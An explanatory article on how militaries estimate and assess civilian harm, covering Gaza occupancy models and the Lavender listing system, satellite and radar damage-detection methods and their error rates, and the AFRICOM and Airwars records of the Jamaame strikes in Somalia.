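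In one common method, software compared the location of a phone with its owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, the software flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. Some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing the person discuss a role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy.

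These systems nevertheless affect the civilian forecast, because they help determine who counts as a civilian. If Lavender wrongly lists a shopkeeper as a fighter, planners will leave him out of the estimate. They will include his wife and children, but weigh their lives against a military gain that doesn't exist. According to Common Dreams, +972's sources said officers accepted that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes, each on one man Lavender listed, and correctly forecasts four civilian deaths besides the target in each. At that accuracy, ten of the men would be wrongly listed. The forecast of 400 civilian deaths would miss only those ten, an error of about 2%. But the 40 people killed with them would have died for no military advantage, and nothing in the forecast would distinguish their deaths from the other 360.

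The 90% figure comes from anonymous sources. It measures how well Lavender classified people, which doesn't show how well anyone forecast casualties.

### Estimating who was at home

Once officers had confirmed a target, they had to estimate how many civilians were with him. The most careful officers sometimes hacked the target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war. Tracing the phones could take more than an hour, and officers pursuing low-ranking militants early in the war often lacked the time.

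They routinely used a much simpler model instead, according to 17 soldiers and officials whom Kingsley cites. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with levels before the war, and from this estimated what share of residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that people had left any given building at the same rate as the sector around it:

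people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike hit a three-storey house in the Zeitoun area of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Two surviving brothers, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, said that 16 members of their family had lived there before the war, but 52 people were inside at the time because relatives had moved in. By their count, at least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left. Assuming for illustration that a fifth remained, the model would have estimated about three people in the house (16 × 0.2 = 3.2). Kingsley also concludes that the model would have estimated only a handful. The estimate officers used is not public.

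The model had several weaknesses. People need electricity and a working network for their phones to register, and Gaza often had neither. Phone service failed across the territory several hours before the strike on the Malaka house. A phone near the edge of one sector can also appear to be in the next. Even a good estimate could be out of date, because the attack often came hours later. In one strike on a money changer, officials had last checked his location seven hours earlier. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women.

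The failure to account for clustering was probably the most serious flaw, because it would have mattered even if every phone had worked. People in a war often gather in a few houses. In a sector with 100 houses, for example, each home to 16 people before the war, 320 of the 1,600 residents might remain after 80% have fled. The model would estimate 3.2 people in every house, which gives the correct total. But if those 320 people are living in eight houses, 40 to a house, the estimate is far too low for those eight and too high for the 92 empty ones.

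If a force bombed those houses at random, its forecasts would be right on average, but a force looking for militants at home bombs houses because someone is in them. In this example, every strike on an occupied house would endanger 40 people, compared with the model's forecast of about three. Systems that alert officers when a target comes home make this kind of error more likely because they steer attacks towards occupied houses.

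A few simple checks might have exposed the problem. Eleven officers who helped select targets said that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards, so they could hardly judge the model's accuracy. From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but internal assessments recorded little or no action for at least several weeks. In its statement to The New York Times, the military did not address questions about the model. Fortune reported that +972's sources had also said some systems often misjudged how many people were in a building.

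High death tolls alone do not show whether the estimates made before strikes were wrong. A London-based conflict monitor documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many such strikes as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. These figures show how destructive the campaign was, but with a limit of 20 civilian deaths, a strike that killed 15 civilians could have matched its forecast exactly. Checking the estimates requires the forecast for each strike as well as its death toll.

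### AI aids to the estimate

Much of the software already used for these estimates makes little or no use of machine learning. US analysts can apply the five levels by hand or with an accredited program, which the Joint Targeting School introduces in a one-hour lesson after the exams. Automation saves time but depends on accurate inputs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that automated tools need precise locations for everything on the no-strike list.

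AI could help more by finding civilians whom the estimate missed. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) of CNA, a US research organisation, drew on analysis of several thousand incidents of civilian harm in military operations to work out how such harm happens. They proposed starting with four functions:

- Detecting people who enter the area around a target while the crew is concentrating on the target itself.
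- Comparing the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate with newer imagery, to find changes such as extra cars beside a building.
- Warning when operators have lost the vehicle they were following and are now tracking a civilian one.
- Recognising protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent.

The first two address errors in counting the people near a target, including the US method's omission of passers-by. The other two could prevent a strike on the wrong target, so they are at least as important if misidentification causes most incidents.

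There is little evidence that these tools work. Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed a drone strike in Afghanistan and concluded that several of the tools might have helped to avert it, but useful warnings are easier to pick out once one knows what went wrong. They also report that Australian forces had tested the recognition of protective symbols in field experiments. Neither the review nor the experiments compared a system's forecasts with the outcomes of a series of real strikes. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military seeking new capabilities because of their value in protecting civilians.

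False alarms would be one of the main things to measure. Suppose that unexpected civilians are present at 50 of 1,000 planned strikes, and that an alert detects them 90% of the time but also goes off at 10% of the other 950. Crews would get 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, and the alert would miss five groups of civilians. Whether that is acceptable depends on what crews have to do after each warning. If they only have to watch the area for another ten minutes, 95 false alarms may be acceptable, but crews who learn that two warnings in three are wrong may start to ignore them.

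Comparing imagery has a different limitation, since it finds only changes since the original estimate. If the 90 displaced people moved into the apartment block before the analysts took their first picture, and stayed indoors, the software would detect no difference between that picture and the later one.

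## Battle damage assessment and its automation

Battle damage assessment exists mainly to help a commander decide whether to attack the same target again, so analysts study a targeted substation closely and the apartment block beside it much less. Software can now search satellite images of a whole city for damaged buildings, including ones that nobody targeted, and civilian researchers have used it to map destruction in Gaza and Ukraine. Their maps cover far more civilian property than a military assessment of one target, but the maps' accuracy scores are easy to misread.

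### The three stages

US analysts assess physical damage first, then the target's loss of function, then the effect on the wider enemy system. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches the method in five days.

Analysts assess physical damage by checking whether the weapon hit the target and how much of the target was damaged. They try to report within hours, so they use whatever arrives soonest, such as video from the aircraft, the crew's report, drone footage and the first satellite images. At the substation, they would look for burnt transformers and a collapsed control room. Cloud and smoke often hide the site at this stage. A camera in the nose of a weapon stops recording when the weapon explodes, so its video can show where the weapon hit but not the damage it caused.

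The next stage assesses whether the target still works and how long repairs would take. This usually takes a day or more because analysts have to add other sources, such as intercepted communications, informants and engineers who know the equipment. A transformer that looks intact from above can fail because its cooling oil has leaked out through one small hole. A headquarters can also keep running on a diesel generator after the substation that supplied it is destroyed.

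Last, analysts judge how the loss affected the whole target system, such as the enemy's power supply or command network. The grid may have routed power around the gap, or the headquarters may have moved its staff a week before the strike. This judgement can take days or weeks and relies more on inference than on imagery.

Analysts also state their confidence in each judgement. The usual US terms are "confirmed" for at least 95%, "probable" for 50% to 95%, and "possible" for anything lower. The same strike can carry different terms at different stages, such as confirmed destruction of the substation but only possible loss of function at the headquarters. The percentages describe the analysts' confidence, and they indicate error rates only if someone has checked many past judgements against the truth. If a developer making labels for a model recorded every "probable" judgement of damage as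 "damaged", up to half of those labels could be wrong even if the analysts' confidence was perfectly calibrated.

### The second strike and the damage next door

These findings inform a recommendation on whether to strike again. If analysts wrongly report a target as disabled, the enemy keeps using it. If they miss real damage, the force may bomb a target that no longer works and endanger people nearby a second time. Suppose a force attacks 100 targets and disables 80, but its analysts miss a fifth of those successes. The force would then strike 16 disabled targets again. If each repeat strike is forecast to cause four civilian casualties, the force should expect 64 civilian casualties from strikes that gained no military advantage.

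Better damage assessment can therefore protect civilians, even if nobody designs it for that purpose. Waiting for the functional assessment would avoid some of the 16 repeat strikes, but it would also give the enemy time to repair the other 20 targets.

In a separate collateral damage assessment, analysts check whether the strike damaged anything besides the target, largely using the same images. They would compare the apartment block before and after the strike and report a fallen wall as damage to a civilian building. They could also compare the result with the estimate made before the strike, although wall damage can't confirm or refute a forecast of ten casualties. An incident assessment covers any deaths reported later.

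Both assessments start from the target file, so both could miss a misidentification. In Minab, an analyst who relied on the outdated database entry would have counted the wrecked school as physical damage to the target, and the collateral damage assessment would have covered only the buildings around it.

### The Gulf War dispute

Wartime briefings in 1991 suggested that precision bombing had destroyed Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. After the war, UN inspectors found many of the facilities only minimally damaged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Power--No Magic Bullet* (1993). The planners had apparently not known about some of the facilities.

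The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, reviewed the air campaign in *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997). GAO noted that the CIA had counted 34 sites with a suspected link to Iraq's chemical weapons, while UN inspectors had carried out chemical weapons inspections at more than 60 locations. An inspection doesn't prove that a place was part of the programme, so the difference between the two figures is not the number of sites missed. But GAO concluded that the intelligence agencies had failed to identify all the facilities, and damage assessment covers only identified targets.

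GAO also disputed the Pentagon's claim that F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets with 80% of the bombs they dropped. It put the hit rate between 41% and 60%, partly because many of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence. Pilots told GAO that cloud, smoke and even humidity seriously degraded their sensors. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a presumed target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. The auditors criticised the military's inability to collect and share damage assessments in time.

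The Pentagon objected to how the auditors used the data. Paul Kaminski, then its head of acquisition, said they had grouped all the strikes between two damage assessments and divided the results evenly among the aircraft. His criticism appears in *GAO Launches a Dud*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial hostile to the report. If one aircraft bombed a bunker on Monday, another bombed it on Tuesday, and the first clear image, on Wednesday, showed it destroyed, an even split would give each aircraft half the credit, although the first may have done all the damage.

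A similar problem affects the finding that forces used an average of 2.2 guided weapons for each target destroyed. Planners sometimes assigned extra weapons on purpose, so the average doesn't necessarily mean that weapons missed often. If each weapon has a 70% chance of success, sending two raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 91% (1 − 0.3²).

Kaminski's objection seems right, but it doesn't justify the 80% figure, because data too sparse to show which aircraft failed can't show which succeeded either. Labeling each strike with the civilian harm it caused is difficult for the same reason. If three strikes land near the apartment block between two images, the later image may show a broken wall but not which strike broke it.

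### Finding damage in optical images

Much of the research on automation comes from disaster relief, where responders need to know which streets an earthquake or storm has wrecked. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts still make most of responders' damage maps by eye, which is slow and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once.

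To automate damage assessment, researchers need examples that people have already graded. One of the most widely used collections is xBD, released in 2019, which pairs satellite images from before and after natural disasters such as hurricanes and wildfires. It contains more than 850,000 building outlines, and annotators graded the damage on a four-step scale.

| Grade | What the annotator looks for |
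|---|---|
| No damage | An undisturbed building, with no sign of burning, flooding or structural damage |
| Minor damage | Missing pieces of roof, visible cracks, partial burning or water around the building |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or the roof, or a building surrounded by water or mud |
| Destroyed | A building that has burnt out, collapsed completely, disappeared or gone under water or mud |

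A typical model takes two images of the same place, taken on different dates. It finds the outlines of buildings in the earlier image and passes both images through the same neural network, which turns each small patch into a list of numbers describing its edges, textures and shapes. It then compares the lists from the two images and gives a probability for each damage grade.

The scale mixes different kinds of evidence, since it counts water around a house as damage even if the walls are sound. That may suit flood relief, but war causes other patterns of damage, such as a hole in one roof on an otherwise untouched street.

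Researchers also disagree about what a model should grade. Some models grade every pixel, others a square crop of the image, and others each building. Suppose a strike destroys one warehouse of 5,000 square metres and 50 houses of 100 square metres each. A model that finds the warehouse but misses every house has found half of the destroyed area but only one of the 51 destroyed buildings. Scoring it by area would therefore overstate how well it finds damaged homes.

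Damage grades also vary between datasets. The scheme used by the European Union's Copernicus satellite programme includes a "possibly damaged" class, which Cioppa and colleagues regard as a statement of uncertainty and not a physical condition. They cite a suggestion to count such buildings as intact, as a conservative choice. This helps avoid exaggerating destruction, but in a record of civilian harm it risks understating the damage, because it records uncertain cases as undamaged.

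Early work on war damage used fewer labels. Researchers trained networks on high-resolution images of Syrian cities because data from the ground were scarce and contested. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) introduces a conflict-specific dataset with six categories of damage and construction. Its annotators label only the areas that changed, which takes much less work than labelling everything. The model builds on a network that had already learned general visual features from other images, and it reportedly performs strongly on this dataset and two others. Good results on images of Gaza don't show how well the model would perform in a city with different buildings or a war with different weapons.

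### Comparing radar signals

Optical images need daylight and a clear sky, and in wartime they may not be available at all. *Rapid post-disaster infrastructure damage characterisation enabled by remote sensing and deep learning* (2024) lists confidentiality and national security among the reasons high-resolution images can be missing. Scientific American reported that researchers turned to radar early in the Gaza war because they lacked timely optical images.

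A radar satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes. Each echo has a strength and a phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites pass over the same places regularly, and anyone can use their images for free. A concrete building returns nearly the same pattern of echoes on every pass while it is undamaged, because its walls and corners haven't moved, but scatters the pulses differently once it has collapsed.

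Researchers measure the similarity between two passes as coherence. Each pixel's echo is a complex number, which holds both strength and phase. If *a* is the echo on one date, *b* is the echo on another, and *b*\* is the complex conjugate of *b*, then the coherence γ over a small window of pixels is:

γ = |Σ *a* *b*\*| ÷ √(Σ|*a*|² × Σ|*b*|²)

Coherence ranges from 0, for unrelated radar echoes, to 1, for echoes that match apart from a constant factor. A dense city block usually has high coherence, while a field or an orchard has low coherence even in peacetime, because plants grow and move. A sharp fall in coherence therefore suggests damage only where coherence was high and steady before.

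A simpler group of methods ignores phase and compares the strength of the echoes. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) does this with a t-test, which divides the change in a pixel's average by the variation that would be normal there:

*t* = (average after − average before) ÷ (*s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

Here *s* is the usual spread of the pixel's values, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of images before and after. With 12 images before and 12 after, a change of two units gives a *t* of about 2.4 if the spread is two units and about 9.8 if it is half a unit, so the same change is much stronger evidence at a steady pixel. The method needs no labels, and *The Economist* used it to assess damage across Ukraine.

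*An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) also uses the strength of radar echoes, but it trains a model on damage that the UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, had marked by hand. The model estimates the likelihood of war damage at each place in the country, at very low cost. The maps are meant for estimating broad totals and showing where people should look more closely.

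### What the Gaza scores measure

*Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* (Scher and Van Den Hoek, 2025) provides the most detailed results, tracking damage roughly every week for a year. The study used 321 Sentinel-1 images to produce more than 3,200 coherence images in two sets. One set compared wartime passes with earlier ones, and the other compared peacetime passes with each other over similar seasons and intervals to establish how much coherence normally varies. Scher and Van Den Hoek marked damage where coherence fell sharply, then transferred the result to a map of 330,079 buildings.

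They checked their results against damage that UNOSAT analysts had identified in high-resolution optical images on 12 dates. To count false alarms, they ran the method again on radar images from two years before the war, when nearly everything it flagged as damage would be an error.

The method detected 86.2% of the UN's damage points in places suitable for radar monitoring, and it raised false alarms in 1.2% of the peacetime cases. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the detection rate as 92.5%, which is the overall agreement. That figure equals the average of 86.2% and 98.8%, the share of peacetime cases correctly left unflagged, so the test must have given damaged and undamaged cases equal weight. The detection rate falls to 74.8% when places unsuitable for radar are included.

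That is still a good result for free images with pixels 40 metres apart, and the method can produce it within hours, whereas UNOSAT's assessments take weeks. The method also produced a plausible timeline of the damage. About 2,300 buildings a day showed new damage in the first six weeks, and the rate fell by 78% around the ceasefire of November 2023. After a year of monitoring, Scher and Van Den Hoek classed 191,263 buildings, or 57.9% of the total, as probably damaged or destroyed. The method couldn't monitor 14.4% of buildings, and the calculation in effect counts those as undamaged, which probably biases the figure downwards.

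The false alarm rate is less informative about single buildings. The method rarely flags intact buildings in a city at peace, but the rate doesn't measure how often it flags an intact house because the one beside it has collapsed, which can happen when a 40-metre square holds several houses. Such errors matter little for a total across Gaza, but a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a particular strike damaged a specific apartment block.

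Racek, Zhang and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Detection of Building Destruction during War*, also use Sentinel-1 data without training labels, because labels are often unavailable in war zones. Their method gives a measure of uncertainty for each building. According to *Using public satellite imagery*, published by the researchers' university, LMU Munich, the method reconstructed the pattern and timing of destruction in Beirut after the 2020 port explosion, in Mariupol and in Gaza. Including the uncertainty is more useful than only labelling a building "damaged", because a reviewer can start with the doubtful cases.

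The date of damage is also hard to establish. If a building is whole in an image from 1 March and wrecked in one from 1 April, the label can only place the damage between those dates. In *InSAR+*, Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026) are testing models that learn from such intervals instead of exact dates. If a force carried out 200 strikes in the building's district during March, even a perfect damage map would not show which strike was responsible.

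### When damage is rare

A model that performs well in Gaza could perform badly in a city where a force has hit only a few targets. Suppose 100 of a city's 10,000 buildings, or 1%, are damaged. If a model correctly flags 90% of the damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the intact ones, it flags 90 damaged buildings and 495 intact ones (5% of 9,900). Only about 15% of the 585 flagged buildings are damaged.

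In general, if *d* is the share of buildings with damage, *h* is the share of damaged buildings that the model finds, and *f* is the share of intact buildings that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = *hd* ÷ (*hd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

If 57.9% of the buildings were damaged, as in Gaza, about 96% of the same model's alarms would be correct. With the same ability to recognise damage, the model would have far more damaged buildings to find and far fewer intact ones to flag by mistake.

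Common summary scores can hide this. In the city with 1% damage, the model grades 94.95% of all buildings correctly, which sounds excellent until one notices that a model which never flags anything would be correct for 99%. Another common score, F1, combines the share of damage found with the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2 × found × right ÷ (found + right)

This model scores about 0.93 where 57.9% of buildings are damaged and about 0.26 where 1% are. Cioppa and colleagues call the usual reliance on a single score theoretically fragile and propose reporting several.

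The Gaza radar method has a much lower false alarm rate, so a larger share of its alarms would be correct where damage is rare. If its 86.2% detection rate and 1.2% false alarm rate applied in a city with 1% damage, about 42% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers can reduce false alarms further by waiting for a later satellite pass to confirm the damage, but this takes longer. In Gaza, Scher and Van Den Hoek found that a second detection followed within 12 days in 63.6% of cases and within 31 days in 79.5%.

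Alarms that are right only 15% of the time can still be useful. A reviewer who checks the 585 flagged buildings instead of all 10,000 does about 94% less work and still sees 90 of the 100 damaged buildings. This is a sensible use of the model and close to what the Ukraine tool's makers recommend. If a developer instead used the alarms to train another model without checking them, 495 undamaged buildings would be labeled as damaged in the training data.

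### New cities and hidden damage

These calculations assume that the model's error rates stay the same from place to place. They often don't, because the images it analyzes differ from those it was trained on, a problem called domain shift. A model trained on hurricane damage in American suburbs, where many houses are detached and have pitched roofs, may mistake water tanks and laundry on another city's flat roofs for debris. In the city with 1% damage, if the share of intact buildings it wrongly flags rises from 5% to 10%, only about 8% of the buildings it flags will actually be damaged.

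Cioppa and colleagues conclude that performing well on unseen disasters and regions remains difficult, even for recent models trained on very large collections of satellite images. Training and testing on different squares of the same city can give a misleadingly good score, because neighbouring streets have similar roofs and shadows and were photographed on the same date. Holding back a whole city or war for testing makes the test harder and the score more reliable. Newer datasets may help by providing more varied images. *BRIGHT* (2025), for example, collects high-resolution images of several types from around the world and is intended for assessing damage in any weather.

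Radar methods that need no labels avoid part of the problem, but how well they work also depends on the place. In Gaza, buildings covered an average of only 2.7% of the land in the areas that Scher and Van Den Hoek excluded, compared with 18.9% in the areas they could monitor. The method is therefore more likely to miss damage to scattered farmhouses than to other homes, and it would probably leave out more of a rural region than it did of Gaza.

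A model can also learn to classify a building by its surroundings and still score well, because destroyed buildings in training images often stand among other destroyed buildings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) addresses this problem and proposes an add-on based on evidence from the building itself. Relying on the surroundings would be particularly harmful after a strike on a single target. The model might flag an intact apartment block because the substation beside it had burnt, or miss the one damaged house on an undamaged street.

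Some damage isn't visible from above. A blast can break the front of a building, crack its supports or burn out a flat on the second floor while leaving the roof whole. Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a test after an earthquake in which visual analysis of the kind UNOSAT does missed 26.8% of the damage. If UNOSAT missed a similar share in Gaza, a model scored against its labels could match every one and still miss more than a quarter of the damage. Radar captures buildings from an angle and is sensitive to shifts in their structure, so it can detect some of this hidden damage. This may partly explain why the radar method counted 175,691 damaged buildings in early September 2024, compared with UNOSAT's 163,778. Differences in how the two drew building outlines could also explain the gap, and nobody can separate the two causes without UNOSAT's outlines, which it doesn't publish.

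### After the substation strike

The morning after the strike on the substation, a clear satellite image shows burnt transformers and a collapsed control room. Analysts report the target as destroyed, with the confidence level "confirmed". Radio traffic from the headquarters has dropped, so they rate the headquarters' loss of power as "probable" and advise against a second strike. The apartment block still has its roof and outer walls. The collateral damage assessment records no visible damage to it, and a model trained on xBD gives the same result.

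These assessments may all be right about the buildings without showing how many people were inside or were harmed. The block might have held its 40 registered residents that night, 130 people including displaced families, or nobody. Flying glass could have killed three people on the third floor without changing how the roof looked in the image.

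## Recording and investigating reports of civilian harm

If a strike on a substation killed three people in an apartment block with flying glass, their deaths would enter the military's records only if somebody reported them and an officer linked the report to the strike. Armed forces make these links through incident assessments. Civil society groups keep their own records of the same events, which often disagree with the military's about how many people died and who killed them.

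Both kinds of record exist for a November 2025 attack on Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) bombs al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that controls much of the countryside there. AFRICOM has completed an assessment of reports that its strikes killed civilians around the town, and journalists and a casualty monitor have looked into the same reports.

### From a report to a finding

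The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (DoDI 3000.17, 2023) sets the rules for US forces. Commands must assess civilian harm that may have resulted from their operations, archive the results, and collect information from outside the military, including public sources. The instruction gives victims no rights they could enforce in court.

The command first has to receive a report. AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report*, a page on its website, has a form for the date and place of the incident and the sender's contact details. AFRICOM's commander, General Michael Langley, said in 2025 that anyone could still use it (Capital FM, 2025). Reports also come from journalists and campaign groups, sometimes months after the incident. One group told AFRICOM in September 2019 that a strike near Janaale had killed 13 civilians in February 2019. AFRICOM denied this in April 2020, according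 to a file kept by Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm.

Staff then have to match the report to a strike. They need a place and a time precise enough to search the command's own records, and if no US strike fits, the case usually goes no further. When Airwars sent AFRICOM details of alleged harm in Somalia during 2019, officials replied that US forces had not been involved in 21 of the claimed events. Matching filters out mistaken claims, which matters in a country that other air forces also bomb, but a wrong date can cause staff to miss a real case. Some early posts about Jamaame gave 15 November and others the 16th. AFRICOM announced no strikes for the 16th, so anyone who searched only that day would have found no match.

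Under DoDI 3000.17, an initial review comes before a full incident assessment, which the Pentagon calls a "civilian harm assessment". The assessment ends with a judgement, based on the information available at the time, of whether the harm "more likely" than not resulted from US operations. NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties* quotes part of this test. Commanders may also order a separate investigation. The Pentagon told the Army to lead the writing of guidance for these investigations, covering interviews, site visits and remote methods for when a visit would be too dangerous.

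### The attack on Jamaame

In an investigation published in June, The Guardian (2026) concluded that US drone strikes on the morning of 15 November had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Witnesses counted at least 15 explosions and described two missiles hitting a Qur'an school. One man said at least 18 homes were destroyed. The reporters also used photographs, video and X-rays of shrapnel in injured children. AFRICOM had already announced strikes in the area that day, without mentioning civilians.

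An Al Jazeera report, summarised in UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, made AFRICOM's finding public in October. The command confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November, but said that the information on 10 to 12 reported deaths and on damaged homes and businesses did not meet its preponderance-of-the-evidence standard. It did not say whether anyone had interviewed survivors, relatives, hospital staff or local officials. It said it could resume the assessment if new information emerged.

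There is strong evidence that civilians died but weaker evidence about who killed them, because Somali ground forces were fighting around Jamaame at the same time. A father who lost his wife and baby said in Drop Site News' *U.S. Airstrikes, Somali Troops Killed at Least Seven Children* that he had seen mortar fire from across the river and about six bombs from the sky, and that he didn't know who was responsible. Witnesses who spoke to The Guardian blamed missiles, and one said there was "no way" the explosions came from mortars. Somalia's state news agency credited the country's own forces with air strikes in support of the operation, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

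A reviewer might also hesitate over what witnesses said about al-Shabaab. Everyone The Guardian interviewed said that the group had no presence in the town. But Drop Site News reports that al-Shabaab had controlled Jamaame for decades, and a grandfather of four of the dead children told its reporter that the group was still in control. People who live under an armed group may not feel free to discuss it, so there is reason to be cautious about their statements on the group, but much less reason to doubt their accounts of the explosions.

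AFRICOM probably has the evidence to settle most of this, since it should have the drone video and know where its missiles landed. If they landed in fields outside the town, it could publish a map showing that, but its finding would be hard to defend if they landed in the Burburka neighbourhood, where several of the victims lived. Without the coordinates, outsiders can't tell whether AFRICOM has evidence that clears its forces or only lacks evidence against them.

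### What "more likely than not" does to a total

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. This is a reasonable threshold for judging a single case, but adding up the deaths in cases that meet it does not give the best estimate of how many people were killed. Suppose a command reviews ten incidents, each with five deaths and a 40% chance that its own strike was the cause. No incident meets the threshold, so the official total is zero, but the expected number of people its strikes killed is 20 (10 × 5 × 0.4).

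The official total can also be too high. If the chance in each case were 60%, the command would accept all 50 deaths when the expected number was 30. Which error is more common depends on how strong the evidence available to reviewers is. Where nobody can visit the site and families can't easily reach the command, many true reports are likely to fall below the threshold, so the official total will tend to be too low.

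The 50% standard is even harder to meet when several forces are fighting. Suppose a reviewer is certain that 12 people died and thinks there is a 45% chance that US aircraft killed them all, a 35% chance that Somali troops did and a 20% chance that a local militia did. None of these chances is above 50%, so if each force applied the same standard, none would accept responsibility for any of the 12 deaths.

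The result also depends on whether the reviewer assesses the deaths together or one at a time. If the 12 people died in separate explosions, each with an independent 10% chance of having come from a US missile, no single death would pass, but the chance that US missiles caused at least one would be 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). Real explosions in one attack are not independent, so the true figure would differ. Still, a command could find that it had probably killed somebody without being able to identify the victim.

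AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Report; 3rd Quarter, 2022* explained that "unsubstantiated" meant there was insufficient information to validate a report, so the label is not a finding that nobody died. A clerk who entered such a case in a database as "no civilian harm" would lose that distinction, and a model trained on the database could not recover it.

### How Airwars records the same attack

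Airwars starts from public claims of harm and tries to trace them to a strike. Its researchers collect news stories, social media posts and reports by other organisations, many in local languages, and group those that seem to describe the same event. They archive each source, list the victims, record what each military has said and locate the event as precisely as they can. The Jamaame file draws on 35 sources, but the researchers could locate the event only to the town because satellite imagery was limited.

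They then grade each event by the strength of the evidence:

- **Confirmed:** a military has accepted responsibility.
- **Fair:** two or more credible sources report civilian harm, and a strike probably took place nearby.
- **Weak:** only one source reports the harm, though a strike is likely.
- **Contested:** sources disagree about who was responsible.
- **Discounted:** the dead were probably fighters, or some other force was probably responsible.

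Each event also has a minimum and maximum number of deaths, because sources differ. Airwars names both US and Somali forces as suspects in the Jamaame attack and notes that its sources disagree, so the attack fits the description of a contested event. Published counts of civilian deaths around the town vary in number and dates.

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Dates | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
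| Drop Site News | At least 11 | 15 November | US strikes and Somali ground forces together |
| The Guardian | At least 12 | 15 November | US strikes |
| UN-led monitoring network | 12 | 16–18 November | Not determined |
| Airwars | At least 21 | 15–16 November | Disputed |

The UN-led figure covers several episodes of ground fighting and bombing, so it may match The Guardian's total only by coincidence. Airwars' higher figure is based on a list that marks 21 people as killed. The list gives names and ages for some of them and identifies others only as somebody's son or mother.

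The list may contain duplicates. It includes Safiyo Hassan Abukar and her four children and, as a separate family, the wife and two children of Abdullahi Maxamed Abow. Airwars notes that he may be the same person as Abdullahi Mohamed Abo Sheikh Ali, and The Guardian's account implies that Safiyo was that man's wife. If so, the list includes three people twice and the total falls to 18. But the list also doesn't mark as killed a pregnant woman whose death the same file describes, and counting her would bring the total back to 19. Somali names have several English spellings and families share names across generations, so such errors are hard to avoid. Because the file is public, others can find and correct them.

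For a whole campaign, Airwars adds up the minimums and the maximums from each event. Its likely range normally includes only events graded "confirmed" or "fair", so a contested event such as Jamaame would not count toward it. Airwars reports the total of all local allegations separately. It is more cautious about blaming US forces than its critics sometimes suppose, and in this case its headline figure could leave out the same deaths as AFRICOM's.

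### Official and independent totals

Airwars and AFRICOM have differed widely for years on how many civilians US actions have killed in Somalia. After a nine-month review of the US campaign there since 2007, Airwars estimated that US actions had probably killed between 71 and 139 civilians, out of 284 alleged deaths. AFRICOM had admitted two deaths by then. By 2026 it had confirmed six, while Airwars listed 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 deaths, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic site, which cites The Guardian.

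The independent total also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. Before the review, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had started the Somalia records, put the likely toll at 10 to 58. Although most of the strikes had already happened by then, the new range was much higher, mainly because researchers added hundreds of local Somali sources and paid more attention to US ground operations. Further searching could raise the total again.

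AFRICOM and outside monitors largely agree on the number of strikes. The command counted 84 in Somalia in 2026 by September, and the New America Foundation, a US think tank, counted 88. Their disputes are mostly about what happened on the ground, which the command now tells the public less about. It stopped releasing casualty estimates in 2025, and DeCamp (2026) reported in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* that it was still withholding them in November 2026.

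The gap exists partly because military reviewers may not speak to people who were there. Amnesty International interviewed witnesses to a US strike in August 2018, and a senior local official confirmed to its researchers that three civilians had died. AFRICOM dismissed the findings and referred only to a report on a Somali website that it considered sympathetic to al-Shabaab. The Intercept (2019) found no indication that the command had interviewed anyone. The Guardian reported that none of the bereaved families in Jamaame had heard from US officials by June 2026.

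Site visits would often be dangerous, and monitors based in London mostly don't make them either. But a monitor can add a relative's account to its file as soon as somebody publishes it. Under the military's procedure, an account might not change anything unless it shifts the balance of evidence.

The military and outside groups also use different evidence. AFRICOM says that its reviewers use intelligence and classified operational reports that outsiders can't see, and that this helps explain why its findings differ from those of non-governmental organisations. This is a fair objection, since drone video might show armed men in a car that a grieving village describes as full of farmers. Outside counts can also repeat a claim made by one side. Early reports of the Jamaame attack in the Somali Guardian and by al-Shabaab's news agency gave the same toll of eight children, three women and an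 elderly man. If both reports relied on the same source, they should count as one, and that source may have been a party to the war.

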